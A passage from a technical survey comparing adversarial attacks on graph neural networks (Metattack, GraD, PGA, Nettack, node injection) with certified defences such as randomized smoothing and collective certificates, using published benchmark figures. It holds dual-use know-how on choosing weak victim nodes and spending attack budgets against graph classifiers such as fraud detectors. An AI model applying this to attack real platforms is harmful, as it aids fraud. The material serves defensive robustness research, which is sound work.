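Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, found the same fault in poisoning attacks such as Metattack, which also use cross-entropy. Let P be the surrogate's probability for the label it gave a node on the clean graph. The gradient of the node's attack loss is then

$$\nabla_A \ln P=\frac{1}{P}\,\nabla_A P$$

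The factor 1/P is 2.5 for a node with a probability of 0.4 and 10 for one with a probability of 0.1, so the attacker can end up targeting the same few nodes repeatedly. TDGIA's loss also avoids this factor.

Their method, GraD, multiplies each node's loss by its current P, treated as a constant, which cancels the factor. The attack then lowers the sum of the probabilities P. For the three nodes in the earlier example, the values are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.05, so the barely correct node has the largest value, though by less than with the tanh margin.

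GraD uses the same linear surrogate as Metattack and retrains it after every flip. With 5% of the edges changed, it lowered the accuracy of a GCN on Cora from 81.7% to 71.4%, while Meta-Self lowered it to 75.8%. The gap was similar on CiteSeer (55.8% against 60.4%) but only 1.2 points on Cora-ML. Against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs, Meta-Self did slightly more damage. After GraD, fewer nodes had very low or very high probabilities than after Meta-Self, as one would expect if the same budget had affected more nodes.

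### Leaving out the robust nodes

The attacker can choose which nodes to target beforehand instead of relying on the loss to select them. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) first attacked each node separately and found that most needed only a few new edges to flip their predictions. They then compared several properties of the nodes that a whole-graph attack had flipped and the nodes it had not. In most cases, degree and margin best predicted whether a node would flip.

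The partial graph attack (PGA) doesn't target nodes that the model has probably misclassified already, nodes with many links, or nodes with large margins. The attacker can't see the true labels, so PGA treats a very small gap between the two highest scores as a sign of an error. This is a compromise, since the nodes closest to the boundary take the fewest edge changes to flip if the model has classified them correctly.

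For each remaining victim node, PGA considers adding links to nodes in the victim's second most likely class and deleting edges within a few hops. It then flips edges in several rounds, choosing those with the largest gradients of a loss that combines the tanh margin with cross-entropy on correctly classified nodes. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy after each attack changed 5% of the edges. The attackers used a surrogate model and did not know the victim model's weights.

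| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.0 | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | 75.8 | 66.1 | 54.6 |
| PGD, tanh margin | 72.3 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| PR-BCD | 70.3 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| GR-BCD | 68.9 | 62.9 | 29.6 |
| PGA | 66.3 | 61.1 | 30.0 |

PGA reduced accuracy on Cora to 70.0% when Zhu and colleagues picked its victim nodes at random, and to 75.5% when they picked robust nodes. The same number of edges thus did more than twice as much damage to well-chosen victims as to badly chosen ones. PGA's lead was smaller against a graph attention network, where it beat GR-BCD by less than a percentage point on Cora.

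The large accuracy losses on PubMed come partly from the way papers set the budget. Judging by the accuracies, each graph has 1,000 test nodes, but the budget is 5% of all edges, which is 263 on Cora and 2,216 on PubMed. If the attacker targets only the test nodes, that is about a quarter of an edge per test node on Cora and more than two on PubMed. Geisler and colleagues make the same point about ogbn-arxiv, where only 29% of the nodes are test nodes. With as many edges per test node as on PubMed, an attack loss that also targets confidently classified nodes may be the better choice, which could explain why Carlini-Wagner beat the tanh margin there.

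Results for single victims help explain why it is better to spread the budget across many victims. In one test on Cora by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack's misclassification rate was 29.6% with one changed edge per victim, 49.6% with two and 63.7% with five. The fifth edge added 1.6 points, so an attacker with many possible victims would do better to use it on a new one.

Dropping well-connected victims is consistent with the closed-form attack of Mafi and colleagues, which makes larger feature changes at nodes with more links. Changing a well-connected node's features affects many other nodes, but its own prediction is hard to flip by adding an edge because its existing neighbours outweigh the new one.

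### Why single-target successes do not add up

In single-target papers, the attacker starts from a fresh copy of the graph for every victim, so each copy contains only the changes aimed at that victim. A whole-graph attacker has to put all the changes into one graph, where every prediction depends on all of them.

The difference in budgets alone is large. Geisler and colleagues also ran PR-BCD on single victims, with a budget proportional to each victim's degree. On ogbn-arxiv, a budget of a quarter of the degree changed the predictions for 92% of the victims. Giving every node that budget would allow a total number of changes equal to half the number of edges in the graph, because each edge counts towards the degree of two nodes. Even if every changed edge helped flip the nodes at both of its ends, the total would be a quarter of the number of edges, five times the usual whole-graph budget.

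The changes also interfere with one another. In a GCN, a new link that flips one victim's prediction also raises the degree of the node at the link's other end, which weakens all of that node's other links, as with Zang and colleagues' anchors.

PGA's results give a rough estimate of the gap. Zhu and colleagues attacked PGA's 276 chosen victims on Cora one at a time and found that 229 needed one new edge and 47 needed two. If these successes added up, the budget of 263 edges would flip 246 victims. When PGA made all its changes in one shared graph, accuracy fell by 15.8 points, or about 158 of the 1,000 test nodes. Interference between the changes is one possible cause of the shortfall. Another is that PGA had to prepare its changes on a surrogate model.

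Zügner and Günnemann ran the most direct comparison of repeated single-node attacks with an attack planned across the whole graph. On CiteSeer, they repeatedly picked a random unlabelled node and let Nettack make one change against it, keeping every change in the same graph, until 5% of the edges had changed. After retraining, the GCN's error rate rose from 28.5% to 31.9%, compared with 34.6% for Meta-Self, which planned its changes together. With about 188 changes, that is roughly 65 extra errors for Nettack and 116 for Meta-Self.

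Interference can also work in the attacker's favour. An edge between two victims of different classes can flip both predictions, and a single-target study would count only one of them. Defenders can also use the fact that the attacker must attack all nodes through one shared graph, as collective certificates do.

### What each attack spends per error

The table compares attacks from different papers. The last column divides the number of new errors by the number of attacker nodes or changed edges. This ratio is rough because it assumes the drop in test accuracy holds across all the nodes each attack covers.

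| Attack | Attacker nodes | Victims | Size of the change | One shared graph | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelshtein and colleagues, random node (Cora, GCN) | 1 per victim | 1,000, one at a time | up to 14 words | No | 0.09 per attacker node |
| G-NIA, from *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (CiteSeer, GCN) | 1 new node per victim | test nodes, one at a time | 1 link and a word list | No | 0.64 per new node |
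| Zhang and colleagues, MiBTack (Cora, GCN) | up to 330 | 250, one at a time | 330 edges in total | No | up to 0.76 per edge |
| Ma and colleagues, GC-RWCS (Cora, GCN) | 27 | all nodes | 28 words each | Yes | 7 per attacker node |
| Ma and colleagues, GC-RWCS (Cora, JK-Net) | 27 | all nodes | 28 words each | Yes | 34 per attacker node |
| Zou and colleagues, TDGIA (ogbn-arxiv, seven models) | 500 new nodes | 48,603 | up to 100 links each | Yes | 13 per new node |
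| Zügner and Günnemann, Meta-Self (Cora-ML, GCN) | no limit, up to 798 | 2,529 | 399 edges | Yes | 0.5 per edge |
| Zhu and colleagues, PGA (Cora, GCN) | no limit, up to 526 | 1,000 | 263 edges | Yes | 0.6 per edge |

If the losses hold across the graph, Ma and colleagues' 27 attacker nodes caused about 907 new errors in the JK-Net, whose accuracy fell by 33.5 points, and about 190 in the GCN. The G-NIA experiment uses one new node per victim, so its value in the last column can't exceed 1, however strong the attack is. A fake or hijacked account in a single-target attack may also accidentally flip the predictions for its other neighbours, but these papers don't count those errors.

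The comparison between the GCN and the JK-Net is the fairest in the table because the attacker's budget, graph and method are the same. The difference comes from the JK-Net's much larger receptive field.

Most other pairs of rows differ in several ways at once. Changing 28 words of an existing paper takes a different amount of effort from writing a new paper or deleting a citation between two strangers' papers. Ma and colleagues could also move word features to values that no text can have, which makes each of their attacker nodes stronger than a real account. Metattack's model is retrained after the attack, while the other rows use fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues picked their victims at random, while PGA picked the easiest ones it could find.

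The edge attacks seem inefficient per edge, and even more so per account. An outsider using PGA could need up to 263 accounts, one for every edge, to cause about 158 errors. Ma and colleagues' attack on the GCN caused about as many with 27 accounts. This comparison doesn't apply to an attacker with write access to the database, who needs no accounts.

### Matching the test to the threat

A single-target attack is the right test when one wrong decision does serious harm, such as blocking an innocent user or approving a fraudulent payment. Average accuracy can hide this risk. The edge attacks on Cora left a GCN with at least 66% accuracy, yet MiBTack flipped the predictions for all 250 of its target nodes by changing an average of 1.3 edges per node. However, a model that fails nearly every single-target test can still label most of a platform correctly while a few bots attack it.

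A whole-graph attack with a node budget, using existing or new nodes, is the right test for an outsider who has a few accounts and wants to do general damage. Edge attacks such as PR-BCD fit an insider who can change the stored graph. Geisler and colleagues also justify running them with full knowledge of the model as a way to measure how it copes with worst-case noise in its links. If the platform retrains on data that outsiders can edit, the test should also poison the graph and retrain the model, since Metattack does its damage mainly through the model's weights.

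Some attacks target a group of nodes, which is more than one victim but less than the whole graph. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) considers a gang whose members all want to pass as genuine, and adds fake nodes to one graph on behalf of the whole gang. The budget grows with the gang's number of links, which represent its resources. Members often share neighbours, so adding up their separate budgets would count the same neighbours several times and give the gang more fake nodes and links than it could plausibly have.

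## Proving how many attacker nodes a prediction withstands

A successful attack proves that its budget was large enough to change a prediction, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the budget was too small, because a better attack might succeed with it. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's robustness and certificates as giving a lower bound. If an attack flips a prediction with nine attacker nodes and a certificate guarantees the prediction against three, the smallest number that can flip it is between four and nine.

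An attack and a certificate can be compared only if they concern the same model and the same kind of attacker. Nearly all the certificates below apply to a modified model that classifies many altered copies of the graph and takes a vote, not to the ordinary GCN that most attack papers use. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction stays the same, so it can cover a wrong prediction. Papers therefore report either the certified ratio, the share of predictions that provably don't change, or the certified accuracy, which counts only those that are also correct.

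### Intercepting the attacker's messages

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* deals with an attacker who controls up to ρ existing nodes and can set their features to anything after training, but leaves all edges unchanged. The defender doesn't try to recognise the altered features, and instead hides much of the graph at random:

1. Delete each edge with probability p_d.
2. Mask each node with probability p_a, by replacing all its features with a fixed vector learned in training.
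3. Classify the victim with a message-passing network.
4. Repeat this on thousands of random copies of the graph and predict the class with the most votes.

The proof makes a pessimistic assumption, that the attacker decides the vote in every copy where at least one message from an attacker node reaches the victim. In all other copies, the victim's prediction depends only on things the attacker hasn't changed, so the vote is the same as before. Let Δ be the probability that at least one message arrives, p₁ the vote share of the top class and p₂ that of the runner-up. The attacker can lower p₁ by at most Δ and raise p₂ by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if

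$$p_1-\Delta>p_2+\Delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta<\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

A message from attacker node w arrives if the defender leaves w unmasked and at least one path from w to the victim keeps all its edges. A path q with |q| edges survives with probability (1 − p_d)^|q|. Treating the paths as independent gives an upper bound on the chance that w gets through:

$$\Delta_w\le(1-p_a)\left[1-\prod_{q}\Big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\Big)\right]$$

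The product covers all paths of at most L edges, where L is the number of layers. For several attacker nodes, the bound is

$$\Delta\le 1-\prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1-\Delta_i)$$

The defender doesn't know which nodes the attacker controls, so the Δ_i are the ρ largest values in the victim's receptive field.

### The bound in numbers

One published setting for Cora-ML uses a deletion probability of 0.31 and a masking probability of 0.794. If a direct neighbour has no other path to the victim, its message reaches the victim with probability 0.69 × 0.206 = 0.142. A node two hops away on a single path needs both edges to survive, so its probability is 0.69² × 0.206 = 0.098.

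Even a unanimous vote tolerates only Δ < 0.5, which limits the number of attacker nodes the method can certify, however good the underlying network is. The table gives this limit for a two-layer network when all the attacker nodes are in the same kind of position.

| Position of each attacker node | Chance of getting through | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbour, single path | 0.142 | 4 |
| Direct neighbour that shares a friend with the victim | 0.173 | 3 |
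| Two hops away, single path | 0.098 | 6 |
| Two hops away, two paths | 0.149 | 4 |

Most votes are not unanimous. If the top class gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the certificate holds only if Δ is below 0.35. It therefore covers two attackers that are direct neighbours (Δ = 0.26) or four that are two hops away (Δ = 0.34), but not three direct neighbours (Δ = 0.37).

The ceiling of six applies only if something keeps the attacker out of the victim's immediate neighbourhood; otherwise the defender has to assume that the attacker controls the nearest nodes. If the victim has two friends, each the only route to several others, the ceiling is five, counting both friends and three of the nodes behind them. Accounts outside the victim's receptive field can't affect the prediction, because the edges are fixed. An attacker with 27 accounts therefore can't break a certificate that covers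 four attacker nodes if only four of those accounts are within two hops of the victim.

### Why the proof stops short of the true minimum

The certified number is lower than the true one because it rests on the assumption that any arriving message decides the vote. A real message has to outweigh the victim's own features and those of its other neighbours. In the earlier example, the victim's vote shares were 80% and 10%. If an arriving message moved a vote to the runner-up only half the time, the attacker would need eight direct neighbours, but the certificate would still cover only two.

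The certificate also allows for features that no real account could have. An attacker who may change only 14 words per node might therefore fail even with many more nodes than the certificate covers, and a stronger certificate for that attacker could exist. The gap between the number of nodes an attack needs and the number a certificate covers can come from a weak attack, a loose proof, or different assumed limits on the attacker.

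### What interception costs

With these settings, a smoothed graph attention network classified 79% of the held-out test nodes in Cora-ML correctly. The average node has 5.7 links, so in each random copy it receives the features of only about 0.8 direct neighbours. To keep accuracy up, a skip connection processes each node's unmasked features without using any edges and adds the result to the node's final vector. The victim's own features then affect every vote, so the guarantee no longer covers an attacker who controls the victim.

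Covering many more attacker nodes this way would require masking most of the graph. If the defender only masks nodes and deletes no edges, a certificate for ρ attacker nodes requires p_a^ρ > 0.5. For the 27 nodes that Ma and colleagues' attacker controlled on Cora, the defender would have to mask more than 97% of the graph in every copy.

Removing some links before the vote strengthens the guarantees. After a preprocessing step cut the number of directed edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606, the model still reached 80% accuracy and its guarantees against nodes two hops away improved clearly. The certificate ignores the size of a message, so each extra neighbour only adds a route for the attack, whereas in the attack experiments well-connected victims were harder to flip because each message counted for less. The result holds only if the attacker acts after the preprocessing.

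On Cora-ML, 2,000 random copies were enough to compute the certificates, which took 17 seconds. An older smoothing certificate needed a million copies and up to 25 minutes, and it counted individual feature changes across the whole graph. To cover one paper in Cora that the attacker fully controls, such a certificate would have to withstand changes to all 1,433 words. Both kinds of certificate estimate the vote shares from samples, so they hold with a chosen confidence, here 99%. The smoothed model gives no prediction when the top two classes are too close in votes.

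The method's main limit is that it assumes the edges stay the same. If an attacker links a distant account to the victim, the chance that a message from that account gets through rises from zero to at least 0.142, and the defender can't compute the new Δ without knowing the changed graph. Deleting edges doesn't cause this problem, because it only removes routes for messages. After an attack, the defender can see how a particular set of nodes is linked and use the method to check whether they could have changed a prediction. But the method can't guarantee in advance that a platform will withstand four new accounts.

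### Limiting how far each attacker node can move

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed won't set features to arbitrary values, and a certificate that assumes this can give a stronger guarantee. Scholten and colleagues limit both the number r of attacker nodes and the total size ε of the change to their features. The defender picks each node with probability p, adds random noise to the features of the picked nodes only, and tells the network which nodes are noisy. Adding noise preserves some of the information that would be lost by masking the nodes.

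The defender has added noise to all r attacker nodes with probability p^r, and an ordinary noise certificate then limits the damage. The proof assumes the attacker controls the votes from all the other copies. Suppose p is 0.9, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top class has 95% of the votes. The prediction is then guaranteed to withstand a total change of up to 1.45σ by one attacker node, 1.00σ by three or 0.35σ by five. There is no guarantee for six attacker nodes, because at least one of them has no noise in 47% of the copies.

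In Scholten and colleagues' tests, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and guarantees than adding noise everywhere or masking whole nodes. Like interception, it certifies predictions against changes to features but not to edges.

### One attacked graph for all the victims

Under a node-by-node certificate, the attacker can change the graph differently for each target. An attacker who wants to harm the whole platform must use the same changed graph for every target, so the successes of separate single-target attacks can't be added together. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) uses this restriction to prove how many predictions hold at the same time.

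They start from any node-by-node certificate. For victim n, let p_n be the smallest number of feature changes that the certificate can't rule out. The attacker divides a total budget r over the graph by making b_m changes at node m. The certificate then solves

$$\max_{b,\,t}\;\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in R(n)} b_m\ge p_n t_n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r$$

where R(n) is the receptive field of n, and t_n is 1 if the attacker might have flipped n and 0 otherwise. The maximum is the most predictions that one attacked graph could change, so all the others are safe.

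Suppose a graph consists of ten separate groups of ten nodes, and every prediction provably withstands six changed words within its group. With seven changes, an attacker might flip any one prediction, so checking each prediction separately certifies none of the 100. But seven changes can threaten only one group, so at least 90 predictions hold. The attacker needs 70 changes to threaten all of them.

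Solving the problem exactly takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions, such as a half-flipped prediction. This can only help the attacker, so the guarantee stays valid, but it becomes weaker at small budgets. With six changes in the example, the attacker can't flip any predictions, yet 8.6 count as lost when fractions are allowed.

On CiteSeer, the average certified number of deleted words rose from 7.18 with the node-by-node count to 351.73 with the collective certificate. For added words, which used a different underlying certificate, the average rose from 17.12 to 971.36. These averages weight every budget by the share of predictions certified at that budget, so they don't mean that a typical prediction withstands 351 changes in its own neighbourhood. They also count words rather than nodes. In the test with added words, the attacker could add at most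 21 to each paper, so 971 changes would take at least 47 attacker nodes.

Schuchardt and colleagues' method can also limit the number of attacker nodes, even when the underlying certificate doesn't. On Cora-ML, they let each attacker node delete up to 16 edges. For any fixed number of attacker nodes, the certified ratio stopped falling once the total budget was large enough, because the per-node limit also caps the total number of deletions. Ten nodes, for example, can delete at most 160 edges.

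The method loses its advantage if the attacker can add edges freely, because any node could then enter any victim's receptive field and R(n) would become the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues respond that added edges are harder to certify and matter less in practice. The attack results don't support the claim that they matter less, since most of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new edges.

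### Certificates against new nodes

Injecting a node always adds edges, but a limit on the links of each new node makes the problem manageable again. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) gives a node-by-node certificate against ρ new nodes with at most τ links each and arbitrary features. The defender deletes each edge with probability p_e and each node, along with its edges, with probability p_n. All the new nodes are then cut off from the rest of the graph with a probability of at least

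$$\tilde p=\Big(p_n+(1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}$$

The large bracket is the chance that one new node has no effect, either because the defender deleted it or because each of its edges was deleted or led to a deleted node. When p̃ falls to one half, the method can't certify anything. With p_e = 0.9, p_n = 0.8 and four edges per new node, that happens at 45 new nodes.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many victims at once. Each new node could have up to four links on CiteSeer and six on Cora-ML, the average for real nodes. Each test used 100 victims picked at random from the correctly classified test nodes. The table gives the percentage of these victims that are provably safe with p_e = 0.9 and p_n = 0.8.

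| New nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, node by node | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CiteSeer, collective | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 81.2 |
| Cora-ML, node by node | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cora-ML, collective | 95.0 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 72.6 |

Direct links account for most of the collective result. On CiteSeer, 140 new nodes have 560 links in total. Each direct link delivers a message with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the attacker needs 35 links to one victim to reach it in half the copies. The 560 links are enough for 16 victims. Lai and colleagues also count two-step paths and victims whose votes are not unanimous, and their certificate does not cover about 19 of the 100 nodes.

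With 20 new nodes, the node-by-node certificate is stronger. The collective certificate loses a few points because, like that of Schuchardt and colleagues, it allows fractions. Both use the same votes, so a defender can compute both and report the higher number.

These guarantees come from extreme smoothing, in which each vote is based on almost none of the graph. Lai and colleagues excluded settings that were less accurate than a plain neural network that ignores the links, but that is a low standard for a model meant to learn from links.

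### One vote per attacker node

Using a fixed division of the graph instead of random copies makes the guarantee certain rather than 99% certain. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the graph into T subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a seemingly random number. Every subgraph contains all the nodes, but each link appears in only one subgraph. The network classifies the victim in each subgraph, and the most common class becomes the final prediction.

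If the defender assigns the links one by one, an attacker node with 100 links can alter up to 100 votes. Li and Wang's node-based version avoids this. It splits every link into two one-way links and puts all the outgoing links of a node into the same subgraph. An attacker node can then send messages in only one subgraph, so it can alter at most one of a victim's votes, no matter how many links it has. With c₁ votes for the top class and c₂ for the runner-up, the prediction withstands

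$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{c_1-c_2-\mathbb 1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

attacker nodes, where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 80 subgraphs and a vote of 61 to 10, M is 25.

This guarantee covers an attacker who adds or deletes nodes, rewrites features and changes links in a single attack. Each node the attacker controls counts as one unit of the budget, as does each changed link between other nodes. The guarantee can't cover predictions for the attacker's own nodes, because their altered features appear in every subgraph.

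Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% at a budget of 200 nodes and links. The certified budget M can't exceed half the number of subgraphs, so a budget of 200 needs at least 400 subgraphs. The paper's default for node classification is 30 subgraphs, which could certify at most 15 attacker nodes. The default accuracies and the largest guarantees may therefore come from different settings.

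At its default setting, the node-based version was 68% accurate on Cora-ML, compared with 73% for an ordinary GCN. Accuracy was 67% against 66% on CiteSeer, and 82% against 86% on PubMed. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, it was 68% against 72%, and the certificate covered up to 50 arbitrary changes to nodes and links. Testing on this graph took 107 seconds instead of 1.1, because the network has to run once per subgraph.

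Li and Wang also compared their method with node-aware bi-smoothing on new nodes that had five links each. The node-based version had a much higher certified accuracy than bi-smoothing, and the link-based version had about the same. Computing the certificates for PubMed took 43 seconds with the node-based version and almost 17 hours with bi-smoothing, which needs tens of thousands of random copies. The guarantee assumes a cleanly trained model. An attacker who poisons the training data can shrink the gap between c₁ and c₂.

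### How much of the graph each vote still uses

A plain neural network that classifies each node by its own features withstands any number of attacker nodes at test time, as long as the victim isn't one of them. A certificate for a graph network is therefore useful only if the graph network is more accurate than the plain one. The more attacker nodes a voting method covers, the less each vote uses the graph. The table shows how many real direct neighbours send their features to an average Cora-ML node in each vote.

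| Method | What the attacker can do | Attacker nodes covered | Accuracy without attack | Neighbours per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* | rewrite features of existing nodes | at most 4 neighbours, or 6 nodes two hops away | 79% | 0.8 |
| Lai and colleagues | add nodes with six links each | 140, for 73% of 100 victims | above a plain network | 0.1 |
| Li and Wang, 400 subgraphs | change anything at the attacker nodes | up to 200 | 68% at the default setting | 0.01 |

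Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to poisoning certificates in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. They tested PGNNCert, a related method from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) that both trains on subgraphs and votes over them. Its node-based version had compared well with earlier certificates against injected nodes. But against edge changes, with 60 subgraphs, its certified accuracy was below that of a plain network on every graph they tested.

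They also object that PGNNCert's guarantee for changed features doesn't apply to node classification, because every node is in every subgraph. An isolated node can't affect its neighbours at test time, but if it has a label, it can still affect the weights during training, and therefore every vote.

Splitting the edges of Cora-ML into more than 50 groups left almost no connections in any subgraph. Gosch and colleagues tried to fix this with ST-GPA, which first trains a network on each sparse subgraph, then adds links between nodes that this network confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second network on the denser graph. Each original edge still affects only one vote. With hundreds of subgraphs, the vote was about 76% accurate, compared with about 79% for a GCN trained on the whole graph. With 800 subgraphs, the method can certify a prediction against at most 400 changed edges.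 A similar step with invented labels gives certificates against label changes. The link-adding step assumes that linked nodes usually share a class, and it takes too much computation for ogbn-arxiv.

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar repair at test time. An older certificate against added edges randomly inserts missing edges as noise. Even when each missing edge had only a 0.1 probability of being inserted, accuracy fell below 50%. On Cora-ML, that probability would give the average node about 280 false neighbours as well as its 5.7 real ones. *AuditVotes* removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones in each noisy copy before classifying it, then discards votes in which the network has low confidence. On CiteSeer, changing the edges alone raised accuracy without an attack from 14.7% to 70.9%. Together, the two steps raised certified accuracy against 20 added edges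 from 14.7% to 72.6%.

ST-GPA and AuditVotes both use the nodes' features to rebuild the links, and their guarantees cover only attackers who don't change those features. These guarantees may suit a platform worried about tampering with its stored links, but they don't cover someone who hijacks a few accounts and changes their features by rewriting their posts.

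## How the choice of targets, models and defences changes the measured result

Certificates don't cover many models and budgets, so the evidence for those comes from attack experiments, whose results depend on more than the attack used. On Cora, Zhang and colleagues changed the model's prediction for every victim node with an average of 1.3 edges, while Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack failed on more than a third of its victims with five edges each. The two experiments used different victims, differently trained models and attackers with different knowledge.

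Ngo and colleagues built a benchmark to compare six established attacks under equal conditions: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, GOttack and SGA, which saves time by searching only a small part of the graph around the victim node. The attacker prepares the changes on a surrogate model and may change one to five edges per victim node, each time on a fresh copy of the graph. The attacks are tested on four ordinary networks and nine with defences. The benchmark took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 for tuning the models and 98,960 for the attacks.

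The seventh attack, L¹D-RND, is a deliberately naive baseline. Each change adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add an edge, the attack draws a random set of nodes and connects the victim to the one with the most edges. To remove an edge, it draws a random set of the victim's neighbours and disconnects the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values. It needs no surrogate model or gradients.

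The table shows the misclassification rate (%) on Cora after one edge change. The GNNGuard defence gives little or no weight to links between nodes with dissimilar features.

| | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
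| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 |

In each run of 50 victim nodes, the best evasion attack flips about 16 of the GCN's predictions and four of GNNGuard's. The six established attacks differ by at most 6 points on the GCN, and the standard deviation between runs is 3.5 to 7 points, so their ranking means little. Against GNNGuard, the same attacks barely beat the coin-flip baseline. With five changed edges in the evasion test, GNNGuard's rate rises to between 19% and 25%, and the GCN's to 65%.

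### Victims with many links

Most earlier papers copied the mix of large-margin, small-margin and random target nodes that Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack, so well-connected nodes entered their samples only by chance. Ngo and colleagues used five groups of ten correctly classified nodes: those with the most links, the fewest links, the largest margins and the smallest margins, and a random group.

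Even without a defence, the attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of the well-connected nodes across the three citation graphs, because each new edge has little weight among many existing ones. In a separate test that changed features instead of edges, attacks succeeded on about 12% of the best-connected nodes and 95% of the least-connected.

Vulnerability falls steeply as node degree increases. The next table gives the average misclassification rate by degree for the four undefended models under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD.

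| Links of the victim | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 79% | 61% | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| CiteSeer | 84% | 71% | 47% | 26% | 35% | 1% |

On Cora, with the same models and attacks, a sample of victims with one to three links would give a rate of about 84%, and a sample with eight to ten links about 37%. The decline isn't perfectly smooth, and the figures above eight links are noisy.

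Choosing target nodes partly by degree lowered the attacks' measured success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed. With two changed edges on PubMed, PR-BCD flipped 36.5% of the GCN's predictions in the mixed sample. Without the degree groups, it would have flipped about 63%.

The mixed sample is not representative either. The ten best-connected nodes are 0.4% of Cora but a fifth of the victims, so 32% is not an estimate of the share of Cora nodes that one edge can flip. A random sample would estimate that share better, and would probably give a higher figure, because most papers in Cora have few links. The benchmark's sample is better suited to showing which kinds of node are vulnerable, if the results are split by group.

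Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, chose victims by degree alone. They drew 20 nodes from each of six degree groups, ranging from nodes with one link to nodes with 15 to 25, and set the budget as a share of the victim's links. A budget of 100% allows one change for a node with one link and 20 for a node with 20. The budget is proportionally the same for every victim, but an attacker may need 20 accounts to make 20 changes. For an attacker with a few accounts, a fixed number of nodes is a more natural budget, with results broken down by degree.

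### Tuned and untuned models

Companies usually tune a model before using it, but many attack papers test one fixed configuration. Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 configurations of the GCN for each data split and kept the one with the best accuracy on unattacked validation nodes. They then repeated the attacks on a fixed configuration to see how much the tuning mattered.

Tuning changed the misclassification rate by about 5 percentage points on average, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. On Cora, SGA's poisoning attack with five edges flipped 69% of the predictions of a tuned GIN, a network that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours, and about 49% of the untuned model's. Tuning made GraphSAGE more robust on PubMed, where Nettack's poisoning attack with five edges flipped 42% of the tuned model's predictions and about 61% of the untuned model's.

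Tuning can also change the ranking of the attacks. On GIN and GraphSAGE, tuning made the naive baseline about 9 points weaker on average, but it made SGA stronger against GIN on Cora and CiteSeer. The effect has no consistent direction, so readers can't correct for it by adding a few points to a result from an untuned model.

The tuning could change the number of layers and how the model combines information from neighbouring nodes, among other settings. A third or fourth layer enlarges the receptive field, so the victim node's prediction may depend on different nodes in two models that different papers both call "GCN".

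### When the naive attack wins

Against an undefended GCN, the naive baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks, probably because it favours well-connected nodes and a GCN gives little weight to a neighbour with many links. Against defended models, however, it caused the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings on the citation graphs (three graphs, three models and five budgets).

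Much of its success came against GRAND, a defence that averages features over several hops and is trained with randomly deleted features. The baseline was the best evasion attack on GRAND in 13 of 15 settings. With five changed edges per victim on Cora, the misclassification rates were:

| Attack on GRAND | Misclassified victims |
|---|---|
| GOttack | 21.1% |
| SGA | 24.3% |
| PGD | 29.3% |
| PR-BCD | 33.9% |
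| FGA | 36.8% |
| Nettack | 51.7% |
| L¹D-RND | 72.0% |

With five edges, GOttack flips about one victim in five on GRAND, while the coin-flip attack flips nearly three in four. A paper that tested GRAND only with GOttack could therefore overstate the model's robustness. Linking a victim to a hub brings many new nodes within a few hops, which may matter a lot for a model such as GRAND that averages over several hops. Ngo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and suspect that defences designed against optimised attacks don't generalise to simple, varied ones.

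The other six attacks optimised their edges for a GCN or a simplified version of one. Those edges may be poor choices against a model that works differently, so the result is not evidence that optimisation is useless. A fairer test would optimise the attack against GRAND itself.

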